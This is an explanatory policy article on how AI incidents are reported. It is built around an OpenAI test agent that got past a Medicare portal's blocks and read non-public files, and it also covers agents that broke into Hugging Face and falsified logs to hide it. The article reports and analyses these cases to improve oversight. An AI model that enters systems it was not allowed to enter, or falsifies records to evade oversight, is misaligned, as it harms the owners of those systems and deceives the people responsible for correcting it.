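In June, OpenAI asked an agent it was testing to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent got around the blocks, read non-public files and left a small test file on the server.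 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old test records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
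| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learn of the breach, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports a gap of 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days without telling anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 30-day delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

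OpenAI searched its old records only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. After finding the Medicare breach, it took time to investigate because it wanted to give Australia a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had emailed technical contacts because they saw the breach as a technical matter (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The company had more senior contacts, including Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who had met Sam Altman about a week before the email (HeadTopics, *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*).

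Australia then lost another nine days because Services Australia checked the mailbox only once a day, a weekend intervened, and staff rated the impact as "low". That rating was fair for the damage, but it didn't reflect what was new about the case, in which a company's agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a ministerial adviser pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised".

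On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator, independent checks of models and penalties for companies that don't report cyber incidents rapidly, with a bill due in 2027. The government hasn't yet defined "rapidly". The federal police had received no formal crime report and had not opened an investigation.

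### Which rules would have required a warning

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Applying the main reporting rules to the breach suggests that the companies were largely right. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical AI duty modelled on the International Health Regulations. All the dates are based on the assumption that the reporting periods began on 11 August.

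| Rule | Did it apply? | Did the breach meet the threshold? | Who would receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | Possibly | The EU's AI Office | 5 days: 16 August |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if training the model took more than 10^26 operations | Almost certainly not | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days: 26 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect in January 2027 | Probably not | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours: 14 August |
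| A duty modelled on the Health Regulations | No such duty exists | Yes | An international body, which would tell other governments | 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify: 14 August |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach fits none of these categories well. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day limit for reporting them. Its other limits are two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in at a government portal might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing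 takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether testing an agent on the live internet meets that description.

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got around a website's controls, and nobody was hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's amended act follows California's definitions closely, but *Frontier Safety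 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives its normal deadline as 72 hours.

July's break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to California's fourth category. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were deceiving Hugging Face, or that the exercise was a test of such behaviour.

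A duty like the one in the Health Regulations would have covered the Medicare breach because it doesn't depend on damage. The effects were minor, so the answer to the first of the four questions is no. But two yes answers are enough, and the breach was unusual and had already crossed a border. The Health Regulations bind states, though, so the duty would have fallen on the US government, and no federal law required OpenAI to tell the government about the breach.

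None of the existing rules names an Australian recipient for incident reports. If OpenAI had reported to Brussels or Sacramento, officials there would have had no duty to pass the warning on. California's law lets the state's officials share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

Some incidents don't clearly fit any reporting category. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms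 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm, so the EU code sets no obvious deadline for reporting it.

By 18 September, OpenAI had given itself six business days to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. But the company decides when an incident is ready. It also decided that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity looked like ordinary public access. That may be true, but nobody outside the company could check at the time. Anthropic said in July that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named.

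### Telling one government first

A developer could also tell its own government first and let that government warn others. For example, if an American company testing an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in cryptography that protects the internet, it might tell the US government before the public, withhold its methods, and let US officials brief allies such as Britain.

That case would be easier to report because the company would be announcing a discovery, and it would be obvious which government to call. In August, OpenAI had to admit a mistake, and its staff ended up writing to a public mailbox.

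One weakness of this route is that it depends on Washington. The US government could decide which allies to brief and when, much as the Federal Reserve chose which central banks received dollars in 2008. It would have a good reason for secrecy in this example, since each extra government that knew the details would make a leak more likely before anyone could replace the weak algorithms. The same concern about someone exploiting a weakness before it was fixed favoured telling Australia early about the Medicare portal. Only Australians could repair it, and not telling them left it open to anyone else who found the weakness.

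### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Researchers have begun to test whether reporting thresholds catch the right events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure with three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An assessor works through eight criteria:

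1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, as some do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
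5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The team applied this to ten documented incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

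| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's coding agent; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a Russian-linked network that seeded AI training data with disinformation |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
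| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults in current rules. One is requiring confirmed harm before a rule applies, even though the danger begins earlier. For example, a developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights but will rarely see what the thief does with them. In California's law, only the clause on deceiving the developer applies without confirmed harm.

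Another fault is judging each incident separately. Grok's users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and no single image would have counted as a severe incident. Financial firms in the EU, by contrast, must add together technical failures with the same root cause.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's figures are clear but very high, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms use more practical measures, such as whether a failure affected 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours.

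The remaining fault of incident triggers is that they treat continuing harms as single events. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Such harm has no starting date and crosses borders constantly, so a simple trigger would either stay on permanently or never go off. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. For chatbots, that would require companies to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously, which they don't yet do.

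This desk exercise is limited because the team chose the ten incidents and already knew how they had turned out. The team also acknowledges that other assessors might judge them differently. Two of the five escalations look uncertain even by the paper's own account. The team escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm on the grounds that each had a high enough combined severity across categories of harm, but neither reached the fourth level in any single category, and the procedure has no way to add categories together.

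The first criterion also seems too strict. It excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The Health Regulations require officials to report without waiting to learn the cause, and an early warning system for AI would also need to accept some uncertainty about whether AI was involved.

The Medicare breach happened too late for Gomez and colleagues to include, but their criteria give a fairly clear result. AI caused the breach, which shared a cause with the break-in at Hugging Face. If "loss of control" includes any agent that breaks into a system uninvited, the breach would be escalated immediately. Gomez and colleagues probably meant something narrower, because they classed the agent's attack on the programmer as only an alert. Under that definition, the breach would also have been an alert, and Australia would still have known to check its portal.

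### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An American AI agent that entered a Chinese government website would cause far more alarm than one that entered an Australian one. The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement gave officials a way to warn each other about an AI accident.

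In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for Trump's term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is nearly the same but uses the term "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, and agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

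The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account describes how the incident channel will work.

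InfoCom noted that the September announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would provide. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

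Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs its own companies to report incidents to it. The United States has no general federal law requiring this, so the American official on the line might have nothing to pass on.

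What should follow an alert is just as unclear. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese power company's network during a test, and the Chinese notice an intrusion from American computers before the Americans call to explain that it was an accident. Chinese officials would reasonably want to see the agent's instructions and records, learn whether other copies are running, and get proof that the company has stopped them. But the records would also reveal how well the agent can attack a network. The call may do little to reassure anyone unless the two governments have already agreed on what to hand over.

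Rivalry limits how much the United States and China are likely to agree on. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. But a channel needs much less trust than shared research. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, when they were aiming nuclear missiles at each other.

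### Emergency plans and missing capacities

China has done more than most countries to include AI in its ordinary emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines also advise companies on preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

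The guidelines are voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues consider the preparation phase underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and plans for what a developer will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. They cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. But the government can act quickly when it recognises a problem. After an agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. All this planning is domestic and doesn't oblige China to warn anyone abroad.

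In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what any government would need to be able to do in an AI emergency. They wrote scenarios about biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and extreme concentration of power. For each possible government action, such as shutting down a data centre, they asked whether it would help, whether anything could replace it and whether officials could do it in time.

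Most of the rated actions would come too late without special preparation. Governments looked better prepared for biological and cyber emergencies, where health agencies and computer emergency teams already exist, than for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 actions at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities.

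These results are early, since the researchers rated only 13 of 65 possible actions, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. The finding about loss of control is still plausible, because few governments have had to find and stop a program running on rented computers in several countries.

### What carries over from other emergencies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how nuclear, health and infrastructure agencies prepare for incidents in similar ways. They promise in advance to notify one another, and they have compatible procedures and permanent places to meet. AI governance could borrow at least four of their practices.

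Reporting triggers that apply before harm occurs are probably the most useful. Health officials, for example, report a single case of smallpox without waiting for a second. A short list for AI could contain the three conditions in Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, plus an agent's unauthorised entry into somebody else's system. A small international office could handle the current number of reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

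The easiest improvement would be for governments to name contacts for AI incidents. The World Health Organization can reach an office in every government at any hour, while OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. A government could publish one phone number for AI incidents and decide beforehand which agencies the person answering it must call.

Drills would show whether such arrangements work. A practice message to Services Australia could have revealed that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that nobody had thought to involve the AI Safety Institute. Mengesha proposes a register in which developers, cloud companies and governments file their planned responses to the same set of scenarios, so that contradictions between the plans can be found before a crisis. Companies may resist, since a detailed plan limits how freely they can respond later and could help an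 attacker who obtained it.

No-blame reporting, which aviation depends on, is harder to transfer to AI. Air accident investigators look for causes and leave guilt to the courts. Similarly, under the EU code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report on time. But Australia is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. A company facing prosecution will consult its lawyers before it calls a regulator, which could bring back the delay the law is supposed to remove. Australia could bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence and punish failure to report more severely than the original mistake.

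### What does not carry over

In the Medicare case, OpenAI held almost all the evidence. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Even if OpenAI handed over everything, few governments could use it. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 million gigabytes of records, with AI models doing much of the reading. Governments can keep better logs of their own websites and require developers to preserve theirs, but they will still depend on developers to search those records.

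AI incidents can also be over before any official hears of them. Other fields set reporting deadlines of 24 or 72 hours, which suit outbreaks and reactor accidents because these develop over days or weeks. When an AI agent causes the incident, a report within that time helps the victim repair the damage and warns others, but only the developer's own systems can stop the agent in time. Faster detection has already made more difference than any deadline. After OpenAI began monitoring its tests in real time, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for the Medicare breach.

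The cause of an incident can be hard to identify, because an intrusion by a stray agent can look much like one by a criminal or a spy. Australia knew the incident was an accident because OpenAI said so. A hostile government could launch an attack and blame a malfunctioning agent, and its rival would struggle to disprove this quickly. Sharing developers' records wouldn't always help. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors exposed the Russian influence campaigns, and that data from AI companies would not have revealed the pattern.

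The Soviet Union and the United States signed the nuclear warning treaty in 1986 despite their rivalry. A country could report a radiation leak without revealing how its weapons worked, but an honest account of an AI accident may show a competitor exactly what a new model can do. The first message through the US-China channel would therefore need to be very short. It could give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and how to block it. Any description of the model could wait for later talks.
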